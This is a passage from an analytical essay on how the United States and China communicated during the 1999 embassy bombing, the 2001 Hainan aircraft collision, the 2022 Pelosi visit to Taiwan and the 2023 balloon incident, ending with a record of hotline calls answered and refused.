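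Washington nevertheless partly met the demands. In his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the part intelligence played. In April 2000 the agency dismissed one employee and disciplined six others. The United States agreed in July 1999 to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and in December to pay $28 million for the embassy building, while China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions. A senior Pentagon official went to Beijing in November 1999 to reopen military contacts, and formal defence talks resumed in January 2000.

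### The collision off Hainan

The 2001 collision had a longer buildup. A Chinese military official said that American reconnaissance flights off the coast had averaged 200 a year from 1997 to 1999 and rose to four or five a week in late 2000. By those figures the increase was modest, since 200 a year is almost four a week. Wu reports that the flights were also coming closer to the coast, which may have bothered the PLA more. At the maritime safety talks in Honolulu in May 2000, Chinese officers complained that the patrols could cause trouble. Lieutenant General Michael Hagee replied that the patrols were in international airspace and that the United States did not intend to change them.

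The two governments disagreed about what the law of the sea allows. A state's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from its coast and its economic zone extends 200. China claimed a right to refuse foreign military activity in or above the economic zone, and the United States recognised no such right. Both had made their positions clear, so the collision did not result from a failure to communicate them.

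From December 2000, Chinese fighters intercepted American reconnaissance flights more aggressively, and on Christmas Day one came within 30 feet of an American plane. The United States protested that month and again in January. An American official told reporters that China's Foreign Ministry seemed to know little about what the military was doing.

On the morning of 1 April 2001, two Chinese J-8 fighters approached a US Navy EP-3, a slow propeller plane that collects electronic signals. Godwin, relying on the Navy's investigation, describes three passes by one of the pilots, Lieutenant Commander Wang Wei. He flew within ten feet of the EP-3 and saluted, then came within five feet and gestured to its crew. On the third pass he closed too quickly, raised his nose to lose speed, and hit one of the EP-3's propellers, which tore his fighter apart. Wang bailed out, but searchers never found him.

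The other Chinese pilot, Zhao Yu, reported that the fighters had been 400 metres away when the American plane turned into Wang. The Navy's investigators suggested Zhao had seen the EP-3 lurch to the left after the collision and mistaken this for the cause. Godwin adds that from 400 metres the slower plane would have passed behind the fighter. The Americans had an interest in this conclusion, but Wu has doubts about the Chinese version too. He notes that Beijing stopped arguing about the cause once negotiations began, and questions whether the PLA had given China's leaders accurate information.

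The EP-3 fell about 8,000 feet before its commander, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. He sent 10 to 15 distress calls, heard no answer, and landed at Lingshui, a naval air base on Hainan, while his crew destroyed what equipment and papers they could. Chinese soldiers detained all 24 crew members. China maintained that the plane had never asked to land. Darryl Johnson, who ran the State Department's daily meetings on the case, later said the Americans came to accept that the base might not have received the calls. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history, published his recollections in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016).

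*Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009) puts the collision at 9.07 on Sunday morning, Beijing time. About an hour later the State Department's operations centre phoned Johnson at home. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, had asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry as soon as he heard the news, but nobody was there to see him. The Americans learned afterwards that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. By midday CNN was leading its bulletins with the story. At 3 p.m. the US Pacific Command published a statement that asked China to respect the plane's integrity, help with repairs, and return it with its crew, but did not mention the missing Chinese pilot.

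Johnson recalled that Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong received Prueher at seven that evening, about ten hours after the collision, though most accounts, including Johnson's own, put the wait at about twelve. Tang heard the news in the afternoon while changing planes in Nice, when it was already evening in Beijing. Zhou told Prueher that the crew were safe, that their plane had caused the collision, and that it had landed without permission. Prueher, a former naval pilot, answered that a slow aircraft cannot overtake a fast one. A few hours later, before dawn in Beijing, Admiral Dennis Blair of the Pacific Command told the press that the fighter had bumped the larger plane's wing, according to Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001).

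### Eleven days

On the evening of 2 April Zhou summoned Prueher again and demanded an apology. President George W. Bush told reporters in Washington that he was troubled by how slowly China was letting American diplomats see the crew. The presence of three American destroyers near Hainan revived China's 1996 complaint about gunboats. On 3 April Jiang declared the United States fully responsible and called for an end to all surveillance flights near the coast.

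American officials met the crew for the first time late that night. Johnson remembered that the Foreign Ministry had promised earlier access and that the officer in charge on Hainan had ignored the promise. He concluded that the ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the military. According to Wu, Zhou had promised a meeting for the evening of the 3rd, which would mean that nobody broke a promise.

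Wu calls 4 April the turning point. Jiang left for Latin America after putting Vice-President Hu Jintao in charge of the case. Tang told Prueher that the crew could leave if the United States apologised. Bush had handed the matter to the State Department and withdrawn the destroyers. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen expressing regret over the pilot. On 5 April Prueher and Zhou agreed on five steps: publication of Powell's regret in the Chinese press, an official American letter, the crew's release, a special meeting of the maritime safety talks, and the return of the plane.

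The letter went through six drafts, which Tang described one by one. China wanted it to apologize for the collision, the pilot's death and the landing, admit that the plane had entered without permission, and thank China for its treatment of the crew.

| Draft | Sent | American wording, by Tang's account | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evening, 5 April | "Concern" over the pilot, nothing satisfactory on the other points | Rejection |
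| 2 | Morning, 6 April | Regret to Wang's family and comrades, but a refusal to apologise for an "accident" | Rejection |
| 3 | Evening, 6 April | Stronger, with Bush's approval, supposedly final | Request for changes |
| 4 | Noon, 7 April | Agreement to apologise to the Chinese people, with a deadline of 7 May for the plane's return | Rejection |
| 5 | Evening, 8 April | "Very sorry", entry "without permission", thanks for the crew's treatment, no deadline | Broad agreement |
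| 6 | Evening, 8 April | Small changes | Acceptance |

The negotiation was less orderly than Tang's sequence suggests. According to Godwin, on 11 April Chinese officials asked for a signed letter before Tang would receive the ambassador, would not say when the crew could leave, and produced a "memorandum of transfer" that blamed the United States for the collision. Prueher would send only an unsigned copy in advance, and he insisted that Tang use the agreed phrase about releasing the crew "as soon as possible". Tang mentions the advance copy but presents it as an American courtesy.

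In the final letter, the Americans told the Chinese people and Wang's family that they were "very sorry" for their loss, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Powell called it the letter of the two sorries. It contained no apology for the collision or the reconnaissance flight, which mattered to Washington because an apology for either might have implied that such flights were wrong. In the Chinese translation, "very sorry" became *qianyi*, which can also mean an apology. The 24 Americans flew home on 12 April after 11 days in detention.

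Returning the aircraft took much longer. American negotiators wanted to repair it and fly it out, and offered to let Chinese personnel ride along to make sure it collected no intelligence on the way. On 7 May, while talks continued, the United States resumed surveillance flights, and Chinese fighters followed them. Tang wrote that flying the plane home would have made it seem as if nothing had happened. American technicians took it apart at Lingshui in the second half of June, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried off the last pieces on 3 July. China then billed the United States $1 million and refused its offer of $34,567.

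### What Beijing was deciding during the silences

In 1999 Chinese leaders made decisions quickly, though they were slow to speak to Washington. The Politburo met on the morning of the bombing and, by Godwin's account, resolved to protest to NATO through Sasser, call for a Security Council meeting, send a plane to Belgrade, provide guidance for organised protests, and deploy enough police to keep order. The leaders met again on the afternoon of 9 May, at about the time Sasser was phoning round Beijing for help, and, according to Wu, decided to restrain the protests and suspend the military and human rights talks.

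Jiang had political reasons not to take Clinton's call. He and Zhu Rongji had staked their reputations on better relations with Washington, and critics were calling Jiang soft and Zhu a traitor. The tenth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square was less than a month away, and Godwin thinks it suited the leadership that students were angry with the United States rather than with them. Jiang took the call only after a public apology, lowered American flags and a signature in the embassy's book of condolence, which allowed him to present himself as receiving satisfaction rather than asking for calm.

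China's silence on the first day in 2001 looks more like disorganisation. Johnson thought China had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. Wu accepts that officials needed time to gather facts, but thinks the Foreign Ministry could at least have called Prueher to say the crew were safe. China's leaders quickly concluded that the collision was an accident and that they wanted it settled soon. But they did not decide on terms until the third day, so if Jiang had spoken to Bush on the first or second day, he would not have known what to ask for.

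Bush made about a dozen attempts to reach Jiang over what his memoir calls "several agonizing days", according to The Wire China's *What happens when communication channels between the presidents of the two most* (2021). This complicates Wu's criticism that Bush should have contacted Jiang privately instead of making demands in public. If Bush was already phoning by 2 April, the Chinese leadership had blocked the private contact that Wu recommends. Custom may have played some part. Tang recalled that phone calls between leaders were still rare and that most business went through letters and ambassadors. Tang's own first conversation with Powell, on 28 June, was about Iraq.

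The dates don't support Johnson's belief that the talks virtually stopped while Jiang was abroad and revived when he returned on about 9 April. Godwin describes a 14-day trip that began on 4 April, and Tang recorded 11 rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April, when five of the six drafts were revisions of an earlier one. Jiang's absence may have slowed decisions, but Hu and the Foreign Ministry evidently had enough authority to bargain over wording.

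In Godwin's view, Beijing deliberately drew out the process in both cases so that Washington had to keep asking, then settled before the relationship suffered lasting harm. This fits 1999 well, when Pickering had to wait weeks for permission to visit. It is less convincing for 2001, because Wu's interviews suggest that China's leaders wanted an early end, and they cut their demands within days. Holding the crew while they worked out their position gave them leverage, whether or not they had planned it.

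### Concessions and lessons

In 2001 each side gave up a public demand. China first insisted that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights, but settled for two expressions of sorrow. The Americans had wanted the plane back quickly and intact, and had said they had nothing to apologise for. Washington made larger concessions after the Belgrade bombing, admitting fault and paying compensation, but it never stopped the air campaign or agreed that the attack was deliberate. China paid for the damage to American missions and returned to normal dealings without accepting that the bombing was an accident.

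The clearest lesson China's leaders took from 1999 was to control protests, which had grown that year beyond anything the leadership expected. In 2001 the authorities forbade students to demonstrate, and within three days of the collision the Communist Party's propaganda department issued guidelines on how to cover it. Police detained the few people who came to the American embassy. Wu credits these measures with letting the diplomats work in relative calm.

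In both crises, Beijing issued a list of demands headed by an apology, avoided speaking by phone with the American president, and dealt with Washington through the Foreign Ministry. China suspended official contacts in 1999, and the United States used a similar tactic in 2001, when the Bush administration told its officials to stop meeting their Chinese counterparts socially and six congressional delegations called off visits to China.

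The Americans had learned to choose their words more carefully, but they had not learned to stay quiet while they did so. Powell insisted from the start that the collision was an "accident" and not an "incident", which made clear that he was not accusing Beijing of attacking the plane. USINFO (2001) reported that even Donald Rumsfeld, the hard-line defence secretary, said once the crew were home that Wang Wei had not meant to cause the collision. Chinese leaders had privately concluded that the American crew had not meant to cause it either. This was an improvement on 1999, when the two governments could not agree on intent, and it probably did more than any hotline to keep the dispute limited.

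The flights and escorts resumed after the collision, but the two sides had still not agreed on how close the planes could come. If either side drew a rule from Wang's death, it did not make that rule known.

### Two memories of the same eleven days

The participants remember the outcome differently. In a heading in his 2009 memoir, Tang claimed that the Americans had yielded and been forced to apologise. He recalled choosing a dark suit for the ceremony, seeing Prueher sigh with relief, and deciding to "keep at him some more". Johnson thought the letter made the right points without being apologetic, and said the new administration regarded the affair as a success.

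They also disagree about Yang Jiechi, China's ambassador in Washington, who went on CNN and compared the United States to a gang loitering outside a family's house. Tang credited the interview with raising Americans' support for an apology from under 20 per cent to over 50. Johnson thought Yang was improvising, because the Chinese embassy was receiving less information from Beijing than the State Department was. Tang cited unnamed media reports for his figures, and other events that week, especially the families' fears for the crew, could also have moved opinion.

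Chinese officials brought up the Belgrade bombing during the talks over the 2001 collision. When Johnson pressed for a quick settlement, Yang's deputy, He Yafei, answered that the Americans had called the embassy bombing an accident too, and went on to China's sufferings since the Opium Wars. Johnson lost his temper and replied that Washington had apologised for the bombing because it was at fault, but that it was not at fault for the collision. Tang also raised the bombing with Prueher. Yet Tang's memoir describes the collision as the first direct friction between the two countries since the Cold War, which overlooks both the bombing and the missile crisis of 1996.

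Powell told Tang over dinner in 2006 that the collision could have become a crisis if they had handled it badly. By then both men could look back on it as a success, but CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026) notes that the two countries still tell very different stories about it. The ambiguity that brought the crew home therefore has a drawback. Chinese officials learn from Tang's account that pressure produces apologies, while Americans learn from Johnson's that firmness and careful drafting produce releases, so each side has reason to begin the next dispute much as it began this one.

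## The Pelosi visit of 2022 and the balloon of 2023

The bombing and the collision surprised both governments, but the next serious quarrel over Taiwan developed over weeks. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island on 2 and 3 August 2022, after Chinese officials had repeatedly told Washington to stop her and the two presidents had discussed the matter by phone. China then fired ballistic missiles over Taiwan and cancelled the talks that the two militaries used to prevent accidents. Those talks had not resumed six months later, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

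### Warnings in July

The *Financial Times* reported in July that Pelosi planned to visit Taiwan in August. When reporters asked President Joe Biden about the trip, he gave no view of his own but said that "the military thinks it's not a good idea right now", according to Marianas Variety's *China confirms warnings to US on Pelosi's possible Taiwan visit*.

Chinese officials were meanwhile warning Washington in private. Six people familiar with the warnings told the *Financial Times* that the messages were much stronger than Beijing's past threats over Taiwan, and several thought they pointed to a military response. A foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the report on 25 July, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China confirms warnings to U.S. on Pelosi's possible Taiwan visit* (2022). Having publicly acknowledged the threats, Beijing would have been embarrassed to do nothing if Pelosi went.

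Biden and Xi Jinping spoke for more than two hours on 28 July. PBS's *Biden and Xi meet virtually amid rising tensions between U.S. and China* (2022) quotes the Chinese account of the call, which included the warning that "those who play with fire will perish by it". A person familiar with the conversation, cited in Fortune's *Ahead of Pelosi visit, China holds live-fire military drills near Taiwan* (2022), said Biden had told Xi that Pelosi made her own decisions and that he could not control another branch of government.

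John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, confirmed this at a White House briefing on 1 August (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022). He added that Biden had not spoken to Pelosi about the trip, though other officials had briefed her. When a reporter asked whether Xi understood the separation of powers, Kirby said the White House assumed Chinese officials knew "very well" how the American constitution worked.

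In 1995 Chinese officials seem not to have taken Christopher's remark about Congress seriously, but in 2022 they heard the argument that Congress is independent from the president himself and rejected it. Two weeks after the visit, Qin Gang, China's ambassador in Washington, told reporters that Congress "is not an independent, uncontrollable branch" and that the administration had "accommodated" the trip, according to Axios' *China's ambassador warns U.S. of Taiwan consequences in rare briefing* (2022).

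Washington had a fair idea of how China would respond. On 29 July Kirby said he had seen no "physical, tangible indications" of a military response, but by 1 August he was predicting missile launches around Taiwan, flights across the median line and well-publicised exercises. Each government had told the other what it would do and then did it, so better communication would hardly have prevented the confrontation. American officials later told Freeman and McFarland's former colleagues at the US Institute of Peace that it was like watching two trains on a collision path. Freeman and McFarland quote them as saying that each side "believed it was well within its rights to undertake the actions it did".

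### Missiles over the island

*Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022), a daily record by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that China flew drones over Dongyin, one of Taiwan's outlying islands, on 28 July and had put its forces opposite Taiwan on high alert by 1 August. Pelosi's plane avoided a Chinese exercise in the South China Sea and approached Taipei from the east. CSIS thinks the PLA probably did not consider shooting the plane down but may have wanted to send fighters to "escort" it. Shortly after she landed, Chinese state media announced exercises in six zones around Taiwan, to begin on 4 August, after she had left.

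That afternoon the PLA fired its missiles. Taiwan and China counted 11 and Japan counted nine, five of which fell in waters that Japan claims as its exclusive economic zone. By Japan's estimate at least four passed over Taiwan, which no Chinese missile had done before. In 1996 China had apparently cancelled two tests that would have sent missiles over the island. Taiwan's government played down the danger, saying the missiles had flown more than 100 kilometres up, outside its airspace.

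The exercises were much larger than those of the 1990s, with more than 100 aircraft and ten warships on the first day, but they had limits. China announced the zones beforehand. CSIS found that, up to 8 August, Chinese aircraft had stayed out of the airspace of Taiwan's main island and Chinese warships out of its territorial waters. A commentary from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, argues that the PLA lifted the restrictions on the six zones as soon as the missiles had landed, although many news reports described Taiwan as encircled until 7 August. China's trade penalties were also selective. *Taiwan* (2022), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that Beijing banned imports of various foods but left alone the far more important semiconductor trade.

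As in 1996, a mistake seemed most likely around the smaller islands. Chinese drones flew over Kinmen, just off the mainland coast, and its garrison fired flares to drive them away. But the PLA did not try to land anywhere, and American officials saw no sign of an imminent attack. By Swaine's test, the episode was therefore closer to a near crisis than a full one, though some writers who call it the fourth Taiwan Strait crisis would disagree.

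Washington was more restrained than in 1996. It sent no carriers as a show of force, and no American warship went through the Strait until two cruisers did so on 28 August. It also postponed a long-planned test of a Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile, to show that it was behaving responsibly. The postponement did not address Beijing's complaint, which was about the visit. When a reporter raised it with Hua Chunying, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, she replied that a responsible country would have stopped Pelosi (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*).

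The congressional commission wrote that the launches had "shattered convention", and the *South China Morning Post*, in a headline that NIDS cites, described drills that "break decades-old tacit rules with Taiwan". The launches ended 26 years in which China fired no missiles into the waters around the island. They also offer some support for the idea that this restraint had been half of a bargain, since Beijing dropped it when an American leader made the kind of gesture towards Taipei that Beijing thought Washington had given up. But Chinese officials never described such a bargain. They said Washington had broken the joint communiqués, which are signed texts.

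### The talks Beijing cancelled

On 5 August, in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight steps. Three ended military talks:

- calls or meetings between regional ("theater") commanders
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, regular meetings of defence officials
- the maritime safety meetings under the MMCA

The other five suspended cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

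Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings but did not renounce the agreement itself. The list also did not include the Defense Telephone Link, the phone line between the two defence ministries, although neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart during the visit. Diplomats, by contrast, stayed in contact. On the night Pelosi arrived, a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador, and Qin protested to the White House and the State Department. China could express its anger through these diplomatic channels, but the contacts it cut were the ones for discussing how ships and aircraft should behave.

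Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* treats the other five suspensions as a form of linkage, in which Beijing made progress on unrelated subjects depend on Washington's conduct over Taiwan, whether or not the president could control Congress. The paper adds that this was not new. China had postponed arms control and human rights talks in 1999, for instance. But both countries gained from working together on drugs and climate, so Beijing also lost something by suspending that work.

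Beijing distinguished between visitors. When Senator Ed Markey brought four other members of Congress to Taipei on 14 August, the PLA announced new drills the next day. The governor of Indiana arrived a week later, and China responded with what CSIS records as a "stern representation", a standard form of diplomatic protest. In April 2023 the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, in California rather than Taipei. China then held three days of exercises around the island but launched no missiles. This may have been the beginning of a limit on where such meetings take place, but one meeting is thin evidence, and McCarthy never promised to stay away from Taiwan.

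### Two lists of rules

Washington held that Pelosi had broken no rule. Newt Gingrich had visited Taiwan as Speaker in 1997, other members of Congress had gone earlier in 2022, and the United States still did not support Taiwan's independence. The day before she landed, Kirby said the visit would be "nothing new". The next day he accused China of looking for a pretext to increase its military activity around Taiwan. American officials thought China had broken the rules by firing missiles in response to a legal visit, and the other G7 governments joined them in condemning the response as disproportionate.

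Beijing based its objection to the visit on the 1979 communiqué, in which the United States promised to keep only unofficial relations with Taiwan. The foreign ministry's statement of 2 August, which Gulf Times' *The Taiwan question* prints in full, argued that Congress was part of the US government and so had to respect that promise, and that the executive had a duty to stop such visits. In Beijing's view, anything Pelosi did in Taiwan was official because she led Congress. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022*, Hua called her the third-ranking figure in the government, pointed out that she had flown in a US military aircraft, and accused the administration of having "connived" at the trip. Two days later Hua asked how Americans would feel if a state seceded and another country armed it. She called China's response "justified, necessary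 and proportionate".

Both arguments have some merit. A president cannot forbid a Speaker to travel, whereas in 1995 the executive branch itself issued Lee's visa. But international law generally holds a country responsible for the acts of its legislature, so the separation of powers does not by itself rebut the charge that the United States broke a promise. It is harder to say what the promise covered. Members of Congress had been visiting Taiwan for decades, which weakens the claim that any such visit was a breach. But before Pelosi, Gingrich was the only Speaker who had gone since 1979, and he belonged to the party opposed to the president, while Pelosi belonged to Biden's. A reporter raised the shared party affiliation at Kirby's briefing and asked why the White House could not say it disagreed with her. Kirby replied that approving or disapproving a Speaker's trip was "not the way this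 works".

The two governments also disagreed about which documents defined the rule, so their written agreements had not settled it. Kirby named three sources for American policy: the joint communiqués, the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, and the Six Assurances that the Reagan administration gave Taipei in 1982. Hua accepted only the communiqués and complained that Washington had "unilaterally concocted" the rest. She described the visit as one of many small steps, along with arms sales and a change to the wording on the State Department's website, by which Washington was weakening the agreements it had signed.

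### A week in February

The presidents met in Bali in November 2022, and Austin met Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister, in Cambodia a week later. Relations seemed to be improving. Antony Blinken planned to fly to Beijing in early February for the first visit by a US secretary of state since 2018.

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed western Canada, re-entered the United States over Idaho on 31 January, and became public on 2 February after people in Montana photographed it. By then the State Department had already complained to the Chinese embassy. On 3 February, the day he was due to leave, Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing, calling the flight a violation of American sovereignty and international law.

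China's foreign ministry replied that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The ministry expressed regret for the unintended entry but did not apologize, although in 2001 Chinese negotiators had rejected an American draft that offered regret without an apology.

The American military advised Biden to wait until the debris could fall where nobody lived. On 4 February a fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and nobody was hurt. The Reuters report *China declined US request for call between defense chiefs after balloon shootdown* identifies the fighter as an Air Force jet, although Freeman and McFarland credit the Navy.

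The Pentagon said it asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei "immediately after taking action" (The Star, 2023). China declined. On 9 February Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, said the "irresponsible and seriously wrong approach" of the United States "did not create the proper atmosphere" for dialogue between the two militaries. Republic World, which carried the statement, also quotes him as saying that the shootdown had "set a pernicious precedent" and that China reserved the right to use "necessary means" in similar situations.

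Washington saw the line as meant for emergencies, when the atmosphere was bad. Tan treated a call between ministers as something the other side earned by behaving properly. Austin's timing did not help, because after the shootdown he could explain the decision but no longer change it. Still, the two sides had things to discuss on 4 February, such as who would recover the wreckage and whether more balloons were coming.

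### Who broke the rule, and what the balloon collected

National airspace is about as clear a boundary as two rivals can have, yet the two governments still disagreed about the balloon. Beijing did not dispute that it had flown over Montana, but said it was an unarmed civilian craft that had strayed by accident and argued that the United States had broken international norms by using force against it. Later that month Beijing said that American balloons had entered Chinese airspace more than ten times since the start of 2022, which Washington denied.

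The Americans considered the stated cause an excuse. They said the balloon carried equipment for intercepting signals and belonged to a fleet that had flown over more than 40 countries. They also argued that they had chosen the most careful way to bring it down.

Beijing's claim that it had lost a weather balloon is hard to reconcile with the equipment the Americans described, although the evidence comes from the Americans. In June 2023 the Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while it was over the United States, partly because of American steps to prevent it. This contradicted an NBC report from April, in which current and former officials said the balloon had gathered signals from several military sites. Ryder's statement does not clear Beijing, since a balloon can be built to spy and still gather nothing, but it does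 suggest that waiting a week to shoot it down did less harm than Biden's critics had feared. The White House had said in February that it was learning valuable things from the device, so by the American account Washington may have gained more intelligence from the flight than Beijing did.

Biden said in June that Xi had not known where the balloon was and had been embarrassed by it. If that is right, Wei may have had no agreed explanation to give on 4 February. Victor Cha, an Asia specialist at CSIS, similarly says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that nobody in the Chinese system "wants to be the one to take bad news up to the top". The defence ministry gave a different reason, but it had five days to come up with a more convenient explanation.

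### Restoring the talks

China turned down another meeting in the spring, when Austin asked to see Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, at a June conference in Singapore. China blamed Washington, according to the notice for USIP's *U.S.-China Crisis Communications in Dire Straits*, a discussion held in June. One Chinese objection was that Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Blinken finally visited Beijing on 18 and 19 June. He met Xi but did not get an agreement to reopen the military talks.

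The break ended at the summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, by which time Li had lost his post. Biden and Xi agreed to resume high-level military communication and the three contacts that Beijing had cancelled 15 months earlier: the defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and telephone calls between theater commanders. They also agreed to resume cooperation on drugs. China added in its account that military exchanges would be based on equality and respect. Neither side withdrew anything it had said about Pelosi or the balloon.

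The defence policy talks met again in January 2024, and the maritime safety talks followed in April. On 16 April Austin spoke by video with the new Chinese defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, nearly 17 months after his last conversation with a Chinese counterpart. Olay (2024) reports in *Austin Meets Virtually With Chinese Defense Minister for First Time* that Austin told Dong the United States would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allowed. Chinese officials had been objecting to such flights and voyages since before the 2001 collision.

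| Cause of the break | Deaths | Who cut military contacts | Defence talks resumed | Maritime safety talks resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | 3 | China | January 2000, after 8 months | May 2000, after 12 months |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | 1 | Mainly the United States | December 2002, after 20 months | September 2001, after 5 months |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | None | China | January 2024, after 17 months | April 2024, after 20 months |

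After the collision, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld restricted contacts with the PLA and had his staff review them one at a time, which explains most of the long gap in the defence talks. The maritime safety talks are a better measure of how soon the two militaries could discuss encounters at sea and in the air. These talks resumed within five months of the collision because the letter that secured the crew's release had promised a special meeting. They took four times as long to resume after Pelosi's visit, although the visit, unlike the collision, caused no deaths.

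The United States paid $32.5 million after the 1999 bombing, while neither the Pelosi visit nor the balloon led to any compensation. But the earlier disputes involved something the two sides could settle. In 1999 Washington could apologise, pay and discipline its staff, and in 2001 China could send home a crew in exchange for a letter. Once the 2022 visit was over, Beijing wanted only a promise that there would be no more like it, which Biden had already told Xi he had no power to give. The sanctions on Li, the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 and then the balloon may each have added some months to the break that followed the visit.

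## The record of hotline calls, answered and unanswered

Austin's request for a call on the day of the balloon shootdown went through the Defense Telephone Link. According to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), the side that wants a call on this link must ask at least 48 hours ahead, and the other side must respond within 24 hours of receiving the request. Applied strictly, these rules would have put the conversation on 6 February at the earliest, even if Beijing had agreed at once. Neither the military link nor the presidential one is a phone that somebody is waiting to pick up.

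### How a call gets through

Clinton and Jiang agreed to set up a presidential hotline in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it the following April (Cooper and Stokes 2020). After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Clinton used the hotline to ask Jiang to help persuade Pakistan not to do the same, but Pakistan tested anyway. Although the hotline is for the two leaders, their staffs have to arrange each call, which allowed Chinese officials to keep Clinton waiting in 1999.

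The Defense Telephone Link took longer to set up. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, but the two sides did not reach agreement until February 2008. The year before, China had tested an anti-satellite missile and refused American warships shelter in Hong Kong ahead of a storm. In 2015 the two defense ministries added video calls. They also chose the link to carry the notices of major military activities that they had agreed in 2014 to exchange.

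An American official who wants to reach a Chinese counterpart on this line must first send a request to the Office for International Military Cooperation, which belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. The call needs approval there before it can go ahead. Senior Chinese officials, unlike their American counterparts, cannot decide for themselves whether to talk. A request may therefore lead to a call, a refusal or no reply, and at first Washington cannot tell a slow approval from a snub.

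Washington has also had trouble deciding which Chinese official to call. After Austin became defence secretary in 2021, the Pentagon wanted him to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xu outranked Wei Fenghe, the defence minister, and belonged to the military chain of command. Beijing had already asked for a call between Austin and Wei, and was insulted by the Pentagon's request. Austin and Wei did not speak until 20 April 2022, so Washington was partly responsible for more than a year of silence.

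Cooper and Stokes found a similar mismatch among civilian officials. Some Americans had suggested linking the National Security Council to China's National Security Commission, but the Chinese body deals mainly with domestic security. In 2020 neither of China's two leading foreign-policy officials sat on the Central Military Commission, so a message that reached them might not have reached the people commanding the forces.

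Calls between theater commanders would avoid some of this, because the head of American forces in the Pacific and the generals who run the PLA's regional commands are responsible for the ships and aircraft involved. Beijing suspended these calls, along with other contacts, after Pelosi's visit.

Several narrower lines have had mixed results. In 2015 the two governments announced a space hotline between an American operations centre and a Chinese tracking institute. Until shortly before then, an American warning about a possible collision in orbit had to go through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing to reach a Chinese contact. The cybercrime line dates from 2016, but in 2020 Cooper and Stokes thought that hopes for it had collapsed along with the rest of the two countries' cyber cooperation. They could not establish whether a line between the presidents' special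 representatives, announced in 2013, had ever opened.

The crisis working group, set up in 2020, is a meeting where officials discuss how they would communicate in a crisis. It has no phone line of its own, and by May 2022 it had met once. In 2017 the two joint staffs agreed to hold a dialogue, but that also had only one meeting before Beijing called off the second in protest at American sanctions over Russian weapons.

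### Calls since 1999

The two militaries used the Defense Telephone Link only four times between 2008 and 2014, according to a count by the political scientist Robert Pape that Cooper and Stokes cite. They also cite the Australian analyst John Garnaut's finding that China twice cut the line for long periods to protest American actions. Use later grew, with the Pentagon reporting two high-level calls in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020, according to International Crisis Group.

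The number of calls rose while relations were getting worse, so the increase is not a sign of goodwill. It may partly reflect a shortage of other contacts, since defence visits and exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term. Most of the calls were probably routine, because the link was designed for scheduled conversations. The table lists attempts to make contact during a crisis or a quarrel, including one proposed meeting.

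| Date | Channel | Who sought contact | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Presidential link | Clinton | More than 6 days after the bombing | Jiang takes the call after a public apology |
| 1 April 2001 | Calls to China's Foreign Ministry | Prueher, the US ambassador | About 12 hours | An assistant foreign minister receives him |
| April 2001 | Calls to Jiang | Bush | "Several agonizing days", by Bush's account | Diplomats settle the dispute by letter |
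| By 2016 | Defense Telephone Link | PLA | Not public | PLA asks to speak to the US Navy's top officer after American operations in the South China Sea |
| December 2016 | Ship's radio | US side | No reply of substance | Chinese ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020 | Defense Telephone Link | US defence officials, including Milley | Not public | Americans deny planning an attack |
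| 2021–22 | Call between defence chiefs | Both sides | More than a year | Austin and Wei speak on 20 April 2022 |
| August 2022 | Calls to Chinese counterparts | Austin and Milley | No answer | Beijing cancels three kinds of military talks |
| 4 February 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | Austin | Public explanation after 5 days | Refusal |
| 16 April 2024 | Video call | Not public | Nearly 17 months since the last conversation | Austin and Dong speak |
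| November 2024 | Proposed meeting | US side | None | Dong declines |

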